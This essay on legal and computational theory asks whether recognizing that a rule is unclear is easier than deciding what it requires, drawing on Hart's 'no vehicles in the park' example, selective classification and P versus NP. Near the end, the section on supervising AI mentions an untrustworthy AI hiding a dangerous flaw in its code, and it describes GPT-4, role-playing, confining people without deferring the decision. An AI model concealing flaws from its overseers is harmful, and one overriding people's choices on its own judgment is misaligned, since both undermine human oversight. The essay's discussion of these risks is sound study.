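# Is It Easier to Recognize That a Rule Is Unclear Than to Decide What It Requires?

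## Recognizing a hard case and deciding it: the two tasks

A written rule settles some cases plainly and leaves others open to argument. Legal philosophers usually discuss this with the example of a town's rule that bans vehicles from a public park ("no vehicles in the park"). The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced it in 1958 in reply to the American legal realists. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart thought the realists had spent so long on difficult appeals that they overestimated how uncertain the law is from day to day. Hart held that a general word such as "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

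Suppose that a delivery truck, a child on a bicycle and an ambulance on call all arrive at the park gate.

A town's rule against vehicles in the park keeps out a truck. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked people which things on a list were vehicles, and they had little trouble with trucks, cars and buses. Fuller (1958), arguing against Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, explained such easy cases without relying on the word "vehicle" at all. He wrote that the town might have wanted quiet, or it might have wanted to protect pedestrians from injury, and a noisy automobile is out of place either way. A gatekeeper can turn the truck back without knowing which aim the town had.

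Hart listed bicycles among the doubtful cases. Most, but not all, of Tobia's participants counted a bicycle as a vehicle. Tobia adds that the rest of the sentence can matter, since a ban on "any and all vehicles" could reasonably include bicycles, while a ban on "only cars, trucks, and other vehicles" suggests more typical vehicles. Hart's rule has no similar wording to indicate how broadly to read "vehicle".

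An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but a ban on vehicles in the park presumably exists for the sake of the people there, and one of them needs the ambulance. *No ambulances in the park?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, takes this example from the legal scholar Richard Fallon and raises the possibility that the rule does exclude the ambulance but the gatekeeper should admit it anyway. A gatekeeper who thinks so has found the rule clear and decided to break it. Another might also admit the ambulance but disagree about what the rule requires, believing that the ban never covered rescue vehicles.

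### Readings, clear cases and hard cases

A *reading* of a rule is a way of understanding it that gives an outcome for each case. "No motor traffic" is one reading of the park rule, and "nothing on wheels that carries a person" is another. A *reasonable reading* is one that a competent, good-faith interpreter could defend. Competence depends partly on the community that uses the rule. In Schauer's example, baseball umpires in the American and National Leagues once called strikes differently, although they worked from the same written definition. An American League umpire who used the National League's standard would have made a mistake, even though the written definition allowed it.

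Two reasonable readings are *opposed* when they give different outcomes for the same case. A case is *indeterminate*, or hard, if it has opposed readings, and *clear* if all reasonable readings agree on it. So the truck is a clear case, and the bicycle and the ambulance are indeterminate. These labels apply to cases, and a small change in the facts can change a case's label. Fuller asked about a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, and that truck is much harder to classify than one delivering groceries.

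*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, a 2024 paper that applies Hart's scheme to rules for AI, restates his advice to interpreters, which is to apply the words at the core and use discretion at the edge. Anyone who follows this advice has two tasks. *Recognition* is sorting cases correctly into clear and indeterminate. *Resolution* is choosing one outcome for an indeterminate case and justifying it. The justification is essential, because a coin toss could also choose an outcome in the bicycle's case.

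Researchers cannot list every reasonable reading of a rule, so they usually look for disagreement. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) told 272 volunteers about a restaurant that banned dogs to stop them from bothering customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight incidents. Of those who judged each incident, 96% thought that a badly behaved dog broke the rule and 7% thought that a goldfish did. They were split over a guide dog, which 48% thought broke the rule. The guide dog is like the ambulance because the rule's wording bans it but the rule's purpose does not.

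*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules*, a 2025 paper on language models, illustrates the same contrast with a ban on shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. Dirty boots clearly break the rule, and clean bare feet clearly comply. Brand-new shoes violate the rule's text but not its purpose.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn disagreement into a number. If x is the average verdict of a group of raters, from 0 for "prohibited" to 1 for "permitted", the disagreement on a case is

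d = 4x(1 − x).

This is the chance that two independently drawn verdicts conflict, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. If we treat the restaurant answers as verdicts, the guide dog case scores 0.998 and the badly behaved dog case about 0.15.

The score combines the indecision of individual raters with the disagreement between raters who have each made up their minds. A panel scores 1 if every rater is torn, but also if half are firmly convinced of "yes" and half of "no". A lone gatekeeper who is torn has a warning that something is wrong, while one who is firmly convinced has none, although the case may be just as hard.

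Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of opposed readings. People may disagree because they are careless or have misread the question, and a whole panel can overlook a reading that a good lawyer could defend. People can even disagree about whether a case is clear, which raises the question of whether "clear" is itself vague. The Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises the US Congress, lists baby strollers among the complications of the park rule, but a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thinks no police officer or judge would even consider banning them.

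### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

Rules can be unclear for different reasons. A word or sentence is *ambiguous* if it has two or more distinct meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "bat", which can mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment. A *vague* term, such as "bald", has a single meaning with no sharp boundary, so some cases are borderline. A statement or rule is *underspecified* if it leaves out a fact or instruction needed to fix the answer. If someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto announces a visit to "one of my sisters", none of the words are ambiguous, but the listener still does not know which city they will visit.

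Whether Hart's bicycle counts as a vehicle is mostly a problem of vagueness. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) gives a similar example. A car is clearly a vehicle, but people disagree about elevators, and individuals give inconsistent answers. Jotwell's reviewer suspects, however, that Hart hesitated over the bicycle because he didn't know what kind of park it was. If so, the case is underspecified, and describing the park might settle it.

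The ambulance case also comes closest to underspecification, but it is missing an instruction about whether emergencies are an exception. The town never wrote one, and more facts about the ambulance will not supply it.

A rule can be both ambiguous and vague. The instruction to "minimize harm" is ambiguous because an AI system might count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well, as He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) observe in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that choosing one of these meanings still leaves vagueness, because it is often uncertain whether a particular remark does emotional harm.

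The remedies differ too. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype, built for an Austrian bank, that checks loan applications against the bank's lending rules. The prototype has one verdict for missing information and another for cases that need human judgment. In 396 checks, it returned the missing-information verdict 25 times, mostly because a rule referred to a document that the system could not open, and the human-judgment verdict twice. Fetching the documents would resolve most of the 25 cases, but it would not help with a case like the ambulance.

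Research papers do not use terms such as "ambiguity" and "vagueness" consistently. *Let Me Clarify*, a 2026 paper on interactive language systems, quotes the linguist Massimo Poesio on how hard ambiguity is to define and to distinguish from related concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity" to cover vagueness as well, Égré classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, and Dong and colleagues count any disagreement about how a rule applies as ambiguity. *LHAW*, a 2026 benchmark for AI agents, separates requests with several valid interpretations from requests that lack necessary information, and tests only the latter. A model that does well on it can handle missing information but may still be poor at noticing that a complete instruction has two defensible readings.

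### What "easier" means

The claim that recognizing a hard case is easier than deciding it can mean that recognizing it takes less knowledge. A gatekeeper on the first day of the job, who has never seen the town's records or heard how courts treat emergency vehicles, may see that there are arguments for and against letting the ambulance in. The gatekeeper might need the records and the court decisions to choose well between them.

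"Easier" can also mean that recognition needs less computation (fewer steps or less time) for someone who already has the knowledge. A case can take longer to classify and still be clear. Tobia cites experiments in which people took longer to classify a penguin as a bird than to classify a robin as one, though a penguin is clearly a bird.

Finally, it can mean that recognition produces fewer errors. This sense matters most to people affected by the decisions, but it is hard to measure because the two tasks need different standards of correctness. Whether recognition is correct depends on which reasonable readings of the rule exist. An indeterminate case has at least two defensible outcomes by definition, so an experimenter can mark a resolution wrong only by using an outside standard, such as a court's ruling or the drafter's stated intention.

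Recognition could be easier in one of these senses and harder in another. For example, a gatekeeper who flags everything with a siren as a hard case needs almost no knowledge or thought, but will miss other hard cases, such as the bicycle.

Recognizing a hard case is arguably easier than deciding it because recognition can stop earlier. To see that the ambulance is a hard case, the gatekeeper needs only two defensible readings of the rule, one that keeps the ambulance out and one that lets it in. Only when deciding the case does the gatekeeper have to work out which reading is better, what a court would say, and how to explain the choice to the patient's family.

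According to the counterargument, calling the truck a clear case means holding that no reasonable reading of the rule lets it in. Nobody can know this without knowing every reasonable reading, and telling reasonable readings from unreasonable ones takes the same understanding of words, purposes and practice as deciding a hard case. On this view, we can't trust a gatekeeper to turn the truck away unless we can also trust them to decide whether the ambulance may enter.

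The dispute matters for AI because developers want systems that apply written rules and use *escalation*, which means passing a flagged case to a person or body with authority to decide it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 paper, describes content moderation that automates the easy cases and saves human effort for the hard ones. If recognizing a hard case takes as much skill as deciding it, a system that lacks the skill to decide hard cases also lacks the skill to pick them out for someone else.

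### Misses and false alarms

Recognition can fail through a *miss*, where an indeterminate case is treated as clear, or a *false alarm*, where a clear case is flagged as indeterminate. A test of recognition needs to count both errors. If it counts only misses, a system can get a perfect score by flagging every case, even though it hasn't distinguished unclear cases from clear ones and leaves people to decide them all. If it counts only false alarms, a system that never flags anything gets a perfect score.

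If 50 of 1,000 cases are indeterminate, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the clear ones will catch 45 indeterminate cases and miss 5. It will also flag 190 of the 950 clear cases. A human reviewer will then receive 235 cases, of which only 45, or 19%, are indeterminate.

| System | Misses | False alarms | Cases sent to a person | Cases sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
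| The detector | 5 | 190 | 235 | 80.5% |
| Flag everything | 0 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Flag nothing | 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% |

The last column shows why overall accuracy is a poor substitute. A system that flags nothing sorts 95% of the cases correctly, well above the detector's score, only because most cases are clear. The detector is still useful, because the 235 cases it flags include 45 of the hard ones, whereas 235 cases picked at random would include about 12 on average.

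The 19% figure depends heavily on how rare hard cases are. If 500 of the 1,000 cases were indeterminate, the same detector would flag 550, and 82% of its flags would be right. Experimenters often build test sets with a large share of unclear cases. A detector that looks precise on such a set can give reviewers a large number of false alarms in ordinary use. With 50 hard cases in 1,000, cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 2% would reduce the number of cases to review from 235 to 64.

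Some test sets cannot reveal false alarms. *Policy-as-Skill*, a 2026 study of AI decision support, has 600 test cases, including 150 about conflicts between policies. The reference answer for all 150 is "needs review", so a program that always gave that answer would get full marks on that part.

How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm a miss would do. Voboril's loan checker flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about, and found some that reviewers had overlooked. It also tended to flag too much, which Voboril prefers to overlooking violations. That preference is sensible for a bank that has time for the extra reading, but Voboril and a bank expert checked only selected findings, so the false alarm rate is unknown. In one of the two misses, the application listed covenants (promises that a borrower makes to the lender) from an earlier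 loan, and the system raised no flag because it could not tell whether they applied to the new one.

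## What each task requires in principle

The definitions of clear and indeterminate cases are simple enough to write in symbols. Let R be the set of reasonable readings of a rule, and let r(x) be the outcome that reading r gives for case x. A case x is indeterminate if

there exist r and s in R with r(x) ≠ s(x),

and clear if

r(x) = s(x) for all r and s in R.

Researchers in other fields have arrived at much the same definitions. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the "there exist" form to instructions to programmers. It defines a requirement as ambiguous if it has two plausible interpretations that call for different outputs on at least one input. By that standard, one doubtful case, such as a bicycle, makes the whole park rule ambiguous. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the "for all" form to questions with missing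 information. It defines the answer to a question as settled if every possibility that fits the known facts gives the same answer.

In *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, Solum (1987) calls the law "determinate" in a case if only one result fits the legal materials, "indeterminate" if every imaginable result fits, and "underdeterminate" if more than one result fits but not all do. "Underdeterminate" never applies when a gatekeeper can only admit or refuse, because if two results fit, every imaginable result does.

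### One pair of readings, or all of them

Proving that the ambulance is a hard case requires two opposed readings and an argument that both are reasonable. He and colleagues propose three criteria for a reasonable interpretation: it should rely on the rule's text, the strategy behind it should have legal or practical support, and its reasoning should contain no contradictions. A gatekeeper can apply these criteria to one reading at a time, without knowing what else is in R. Once both readings pass, the case stays hard whatever other readings are found, unless the rule changes or one of the two turns out to be unreasonable.

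A case cannot be proved clear in this way. Even if ten readings of the park rule all exclude the truck, an eleventh might allow it. Someone could suggest that the rule applies only to visitors, and that a truck supplying the park's café is not a visitor. To keep calling the case clear, the gatekeeper has to reject this reading as unreasonable, along with any other that would allow the truck, including those nobody has thought of yet.

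EU law has a procedure with the same imbalance. National courts of last instance must refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice, with some exceptions. *Cilfit Still Fits*, an article in the European Constitutional Law Review, lists these exceptions, one of which covers points so obvious that they leave no room for reasonable doubt. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2021 that, before relying on this exception, a national court must be convinced that the matter would be equally obvious to the other member states' courts of last instance and to the Court of Justice. Showing that a point is unclear takes much less. Verfassungsblog (2021) describes an earlier judgment in which conflicting national case law, together with difficulties of interpretation in various member states, ruled out the exception, though the 2021 judgment slightly relaxed this.

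There is therefore a strong argument that recognition is the easier task when it means flagging a case as unclear, but the counterargument is strong when it means confirming that a case is clear. A working system has to do both, because it treats any case it doesn't flag as clear. Quickly proving that the ambulance case is hard doesn't help the system determine whether the truck case is clear.

### Checking for disagreement without a list

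For some well-defined sets of readings, a person can establish that a case is clear without knowing every reasonable reading. This contradicts another claim in the counterargument, and research on *selective classification* explains why it is possible. A selective classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories but may decline to answer. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and its *risk* is its error rate on those cases.

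El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked how often a classifier can answer if it must never be wrong. The classifier starts with a set of candidate rules for labeling cases and a sample of correctly labeled examples. It discards every rule that mislabels an example, and it answers a new case only if all the remaining rules give it the same label. If the true rule was among the candidates at the start, it is never discarded, so a unanimous answer must be correct.

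Suppose a gatekeeper knows only that past gatekeepers admitted a 15 kg bicycle and a 40 kg cargo bike and turned away a 200 kg motorcycle and a 1,500 kg car. The gatekeeper assumes they were applying a weight limit. Any limit between 40 and 200 kg fits the record, so infinitely many hypotheses remain possible. The gatekeeper should abstain on a 100 kg electric cart, since a limit of 80 kg would exclude it and a limit of 150 kg would admit it. But the gatekeeper can turn away a 3,000 kg truck, since any limit high enough to admit it would also have admitted the car.

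The gatekeeper could find this out without going through every possible limit. El-Yaniv and Wiener's test adds the new case to the record with one label, then with the other label instead, and checks each time whether any hypothesis still fits. If both versions can be fitted, the hypotheses disagree and the classifier abstains. If only one can, the hypotheses are unanimous, so two checks are enough even when there are infinitely many hypotheses. With several measurements instead of one, the weight limit becomes a line or plane that separates the admitted cases from the excluded ones, and fast algorithms can check whether such a separation is possible.

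El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other strategy can guarantee zero errors and answer more cases. A classifier that answers a case on which two surviving hypotheses disagree may contradict the true rule. The cautious strategy can still answer most cases. By their formula, a classifier that uses it with 100 hypotheses and 1,000 random examples has a 95% probability of being able to answer more than 92% of cases from the same source.

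The guarantee depends on the set of hypotheses including the right one, even though the gatekeeper doesn't need to list every hypothesis. If a 4,000 kg ambulance arrives at the gate, a gatekeeper using the weight-limit method will turn it away as a clear case, because no weight limit makes an exception for emergencies.

A set of hypotheses can also be too flexible. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe cases that lie along two arcs bulging toward each other, with hypotheses consisting of all the straight lines that could separate them. However many examples the classifier has seen, some surviving line cuts a new case off from its neighbors, so coverage is zero. They constructed this as a worst case, and prove that coverage is much better for some more ordinary distributions of data. But the same thing could happen with rules. If R included every reading that an ingenious lawyer could invent, there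 might be no clear cases left. The truck is a clear case largely because R includes only reasonable readings.

Real records also contain mistakes, so there may be no hypothesis that fits every case. In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), El-Yaniv and Wiener replaced the yes-or-no check with a graded one. Their method finds the hypothesis that best fits the record, then the best-fitting one that gives the new case the opposite label. They call the gap between the two error rates the "disbelief index". When the gap is very small, the classifier abstains because the data give little reason to prefer either label.

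Finding the best fit exactly is computationally difficult, so they approximated it. They tested the method on six medical datasets, training on 100 cases at a time and testing on 200. On five of the six, it did better than the usual approach, which abstains on cases near the boundary between categories. On the other, the two did about equally well. On the Pima dataset, the usual approach never got its error rate below 8%, however many cases it rejected, while the new method's error rate fell steadily to zero. The new method took substantially longer to run.

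A gatekeeper can similarly test the rule's wording by making the best case for the opposite outcome and seeing how strained it is. The best case for admitting the grocery truck is weak, but the best case for admitting the ambulance is about as strong as the case for excluding it. Making a serious case for each outcome may reveal more than listing many readings that all support the same one.

A search is sometimes unnecessary. Khosravani's *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) studies image classifiers and assumes a limit on how fast a classifier's margin for one label can change between similar images. Suppose that every classifier being considered ranks "cat" first for a certain picture by a margin of at least 2, and that this margin can shrink by at most 1 per unit of distance. For another picture at a distance of 1.5, they must all still rank "cat" first, by at least 0.5. At a distance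 of 3, agreement is no longer guaranteed, and the program abstains unless other labeled pictures provide the guarantee. Khosravani points out that this certifies only that the classifiers agree, not that they are correct, since they could all be wrong together.

A rule is clear in a given case as long as all its reasonable readings agree on that case. A computer can prove that no weight limit admits a truck while excluding a lighter car. It can't prove in a comparable way that no competent, good-faith interpreter of "no vehicles in the park" could defend admitting the truck, because nobody has a mathematical description of that rule's reasonable readings.

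A classifier's hypotheses disagree because it has seen too few examples, and more labels would usually narrow them down. But lawyers may disagree about the ambulance even with every fact in front of them, and then only a new decision would help. He et al. note that *stare decisis*, the doctrine that courts should follow earlier rulings, narrows the range of acceptable readings.

Judging that a rule is clear in a particular case requires a well-defined set of readings and a way to search it, but not a full list of them. For most written rules, however, the set is not well defined and the search is incomplete, so a verdict of "clear" means that the search found no good reading that would decide the case the other way.

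### How much a partial search misses

How far to trust such a verdict depends on how hard the missing reading is to find. Suppose that a gatekeeper already has the ordinary reading of a rule in mind and is looking for a dissenting one. If the dissenting reading has a probability p of coming up on each independent try, the chance that n tries all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a 5% chance of finding the dissenting reading, 20 tries will miss it 36% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires 59 tries.

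| Chance of finding the reading on each try | Missed after 5 tries | Missed after 20 tries | Tries for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | less than 0.001% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 299 |

The ambulance probably belongs in the top row, since most people think of an exception for emergencies almost at once. An obscure clash between two definitions in a long contract might belong in the bottom row, since even a diligent reader could miss it. For the purposes of recognition, both are simply hard cases, despite this difference in how easy they are to spot.

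A system that looks for dissenting readings spends most of its tries on cases that turn out to be clear. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are hard, and each hard case has a dissenting reading with a 5% chance of coming up on each try. If the system allows up to 59 tries per case and stops when it finds the dissenting reading, it uses about 19 tries on the average hard case, counting the few where it never finds one. It uses all 59 on every clear case. The total is about 57,000 tries, 98% of them on the 950 clear cases.

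A shorter search may still be good enough. With 20 tries per case, the same system would miss about 18 of the 50 hard cases. It would pass 968 cases as clear, and about 1.9% of those would be hard, compared with 5% of cases before the search. That share is low in large part because hard cases are rare; the search would still miss more than a third of them.

These calculations assume that the tries are independent, but in practice they often are not. A gatekeeper who has never heard of a legal exception will not come up with it by thinking about the rule for another hour. If blind spots like this hide the dissenting reading in 30% of hard cases, the system will miss at least 30% of those cases however many tries it gets.

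He and colleagues used a panel of five language models to represent all reasonable interpreters. The models judged whether chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This is good evidence that the models apply many of the rules inconsistently, though a model that disagrees alone may have made a mistake rather than found a reasonable reading.

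Unanimity on such a panel is weaker evidence that a case is clear. Even if the five models were independent and each had a 5% chance of adopting a particular reading, all five would miss it 77% of the time. They also come from only three model families, and all five tended to read rules broadly without instructions on how to interpret them, so they could easily overlook the same narrow reading.

Directing the search can help with this. In another experiment, He and colleagues gave a single model 12 interpretive strategies, most of them based on the canons that courts use to interpret statutes. One called for a narrow reading and another for a broad one. Telling a model to read narrowly should make it more likely to find a narrow reading than asking it the same open question again, just as forcing the opposite label is more efficient than drawing hypotheses at random. But the strategies cover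 only the kinds of disagreement that their designers thought of.

### What deciding a hard case takes

Someone who has found two opposed readings of a rule can pass the case on, but whoever decides the case has to rank the readings. He and colleagues list precedent, the hierarchy of laws and the canons of interpretation among the tools courts use for this. For example, a higher law that gave ambulances a right of way would take precedence over the town's rule.

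These tools don't always produce a ranking. *Does the Law Ever Run Out?* (Capps, 2025) cites the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's observation that two canons can apply to the same question and support opposite answers. The US copyright test for fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, has a similar problem. It has four factors, but Congress did not specify how much weight each should get, and courts have rejected simply counting them. Two judges could therefore agree on all the arguments for each side and still disagree about which side wins.

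When a case is unclear because facts are missing, deciding it can take many more facts than noticing the gap. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a player trying to guess an animal knows only that it can swim. Thinking of a penguin and a dolphin is enough to see that the answer is open. But if the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle, the player may also need to know whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. The language models that Huang and colleagues tested usually recognized that they needed more information but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high.

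A decision also needs reasons, including a reason for rejecting a reading that a competent interpreter could defend. But a court that treats a point of EU law as clear may have to give reasons too. According to *Cilfit Still Fits*, the 2021 judgment gave national courts of last instance a new duty to do so.

Finally, a decision needs authority. Anyone, including a child on a bicycle, can point out that a rule has two readings, but the town may not want the child to choose between them. People who agree that a text is ambiguous can still disagree about who should settle it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that judges may not defer to a government agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The dissenting justices thought that when Congress's instructions run out, the remaining choice is more a matter of policy than of law.

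A default rule can make resolution very easy, even though it otherwise seems like the more demanding task. Under the rule of lenity, a court resolves an indeterminate criminal law in the defendant's favor. Capps argues that burdens of persuasion do the same for every kind of gap in American law, because a party that can't prove what it has to prove loses. In one of Capps's examples, a town bans yellow houses and sues the owner of a house whose color is on the border between yellow and orange. If it isn't true that the house is yellow, the town cannot carry its burden, and the owner wins without anyone having to work out the best boundary for "yellow".

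The town could adopt a similar default for its park, such as "if the rule is unclear, let them in". The gatekeeper could then resolve every unclear case in a second, but would still need to know which cases were unclear, since the default doesn't apply to clear ones like the truck. Almost all the remaining effort would go into recognizing unclear cases. The same would be true if the gatekeeper decided them by tossing a coin.

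Even without a default rule, resolution can be easier than recognition if any defensible outcome is acceptable. A gatekeeper who thinks of only one reasonable reading can apply it to the ambulance and give a respectable reason for the result. To notice that the case is hard, the gatekeeper must also think of a second reasonable reading. People and programs can therefore decide hard cases, sometimes well, without detecting that they are hard.

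He and colleagues describe an exchange in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. After the model was told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. When told later that some time had passed, it released them because further confinement might do more harm than good. Whether or not either decision was defensible, the model chose between competing ideas of harm without treating the choice as someone else's to make.

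The standard is much higher if only the best outcome counts. The majority in *Loper Bright* wrote that statutes must have a "single, best meaning", and Capps tentatively defends the view that American law directs judges to one outcome in all or nearly all cases. On that view, a hard case has a right answer, even though competent people can defend a wrong one. To be sure of the right answer, a judge has to know that no other reading is better. This is a claim about every reading, as is the claim that a case is clear.

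Even then, being able to do one task doesn't guarantee being able to do the other. Finding the best reading requires ranking the readings, while recognizing a hard case requires a cutoff between reasonable and unreasonable ones. A judge might be certain that the town should admit the ambulance and still be unsure whether the argument for keeping it out is reasonable.

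## The comparison with checking an answer being easier than finding one

The claim that a hard case is easier to recognize than to decide resembles the better-known claim that an answer is easier to check than to find. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku puzzle can still check a friend's solution in a couple of minutes. If recognizing a hard case is a kind of checking and deciding it is a kind of finding, then a system that passes hard cases to a person relies on a difference in difficulty that many other tasks share.

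The comparison is weak in one respect, because someone checking an answer already has that answer, while a gatekeeper deciding whether a case is clear starts with only the rule and the case. How much this difference matters depends on what makes checking easy.

### P and NP

Computer scientists make the idea precise with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a program can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. For example, deciding whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution is a problem in NP, and a correctly filled grid is the certificate.

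Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve a problem quickly can confirm a "yes" without help. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that the question was still open on November 28, 2026, after 55 years, and that most computer scientists believe P and NP are different.

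Experts disagree about how soon a proof will come. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on a complexity theory blog, predicts that neither people nor machines will find one in the author's lifetime. To prove that P ≠ NP, a mathematician has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones that work in strange ways and do no searching. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs about a related mathematical question. Basu and Sabin quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that same week that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

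Ruling out every algorithm is like certifying that a case is clear, since both require showing that something does not exist. One reader of the blog post pointed out that this is sometimes simple. A short proof shows that no algorithm, however slow, can solve the halting problem, the task of telling whether any program will eventually stop.

The halting problem also shows that checking can be harder than finding. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello", but no method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. NP excludes such problems because it is defined to contain only problems with easily checked certificates. A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore show that some answers are easy to check and hard to find, but not that checking is easier in general.

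Similarly, a town clerk writing a training manual can easily invent a clear case of a rule, such as a bus full of tourists, but the gatekeeper has to classify whatever turns up.

### Supervising AI systems

The claim matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because researchers hope to supervise systems whose work they could not have done themselves. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave "evaluation is easier than generation" as a reason for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to do most alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it.

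Leike's evidence ranged from sports, where spectators who could never compete can tell who is winning, to academic peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend 12 hours in total reviewing it. Yet reviewing committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. The reviewers picked up a real but noisy signal in about a hundredth of the time it took to write the papers.

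Leike also listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and shoppers struggle to judge nutritional supplements because a proper test needs a laboratory. Checking also gets harder when someone has a reason to hide a flaw. If an untrustworthy AI system has written code that would be dangerous to run, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the problem.

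Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made the broader claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that, in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was responding to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he understood to think that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research.

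John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, thinks that checking an answer is not generally easier than finding one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces a huge difference between his worldview and Christiano's to this point, because if checking is generally easy, people can generally delegate work and trust what they get back. Buyers of household goods can easily check some things, such as whether a chair is comfortable to sit on, but miss others that matter. Someone with a badly placed screen may notice only a sore neck hours later, and still not know the cause. In many fields, most of an expert's knowledge consists of knowing what to look for.

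Defenders of the claim reply that the buyer still got a usable chair, which is more than most buyers could have made. They add that a check doesn't have to catch everything. An auditor who catches a fair share of frauds can make fraud not worth the risk, even if many get through. They respond to the halting problem by saying that a customer who wants a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one.

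The reply about auditors applies to rules if a few misses do little harm. The one about sending programs back applies less well, since a gatekeeper can't ask for a less confusing vehicle. The nearest equivalent is to escalate every case that isn't obviously clear, though this produces false alarms. Wentworth's objection applies easily. A gatekeeper who turns away a truck has checked only the readings of the rule that came to mind, and may have missed the one that matters.

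Supervision has also made less progress where standards are vague. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike was more optimistic about alignment than ever, but reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" despite spending much of 2025 on them. Leike's best guess is that the labeled fuzzy tasks researchers have don't benefit from reasoning. Judging whether someone could defend a reading of a rule is probably a fuzzy task too.

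### What makes an answer easy to check

Whether checking an answer is easier than finding one depends on the task, and Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) compares several. Sudokus are much easier to check than to solve. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some answers take far longer to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

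Preparation can make checking easier. Anyone with an answer key can check the answer to a competition math problem, and a thorough set of tests makes code similarly easy to check. A town could prepare for its park rule by writing down the known competing readings. The gatekeeper would then apply each reading to the case and flag the case if the readings gave different results. This would make unclear cases quick to recognize, but it would only cover readings the town had listed.

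Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is easy to verify if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and if a fast and reliable check can score many solutions at once, preferably ranking them instead of just passing or failing them. People often disagree about whether a rule is unclear. A developer can label the ambulance case "unclear" and train a model on that label, but a lawyer who thinks the rule plainly covers ambulances will say the label is wrong. If Wei is right, developers will find it easier to train a model to solve Sudokus than to recognize hard cases, even if people find recognition easier.

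### The gap in language models

*The Generative AI Paradox* (Peter West and colleagues, 2023) found that models could outdo people at producing text and images but did worse than people on tests of understanding, such as picking the right answer from several candidates. This doesn't show that checking is harder than generating, because it compares models with people. A model that is better than people at generating and worse than them at choosing can still make fewer errors when it chooses than when it generates. The models tested are also several generations old.

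A more recent example is OpenAI's AI-generated proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down under certain conditions. Finding the proof took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. OpenAI also produced a version that it checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. The Lean verification took another 17 hours, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

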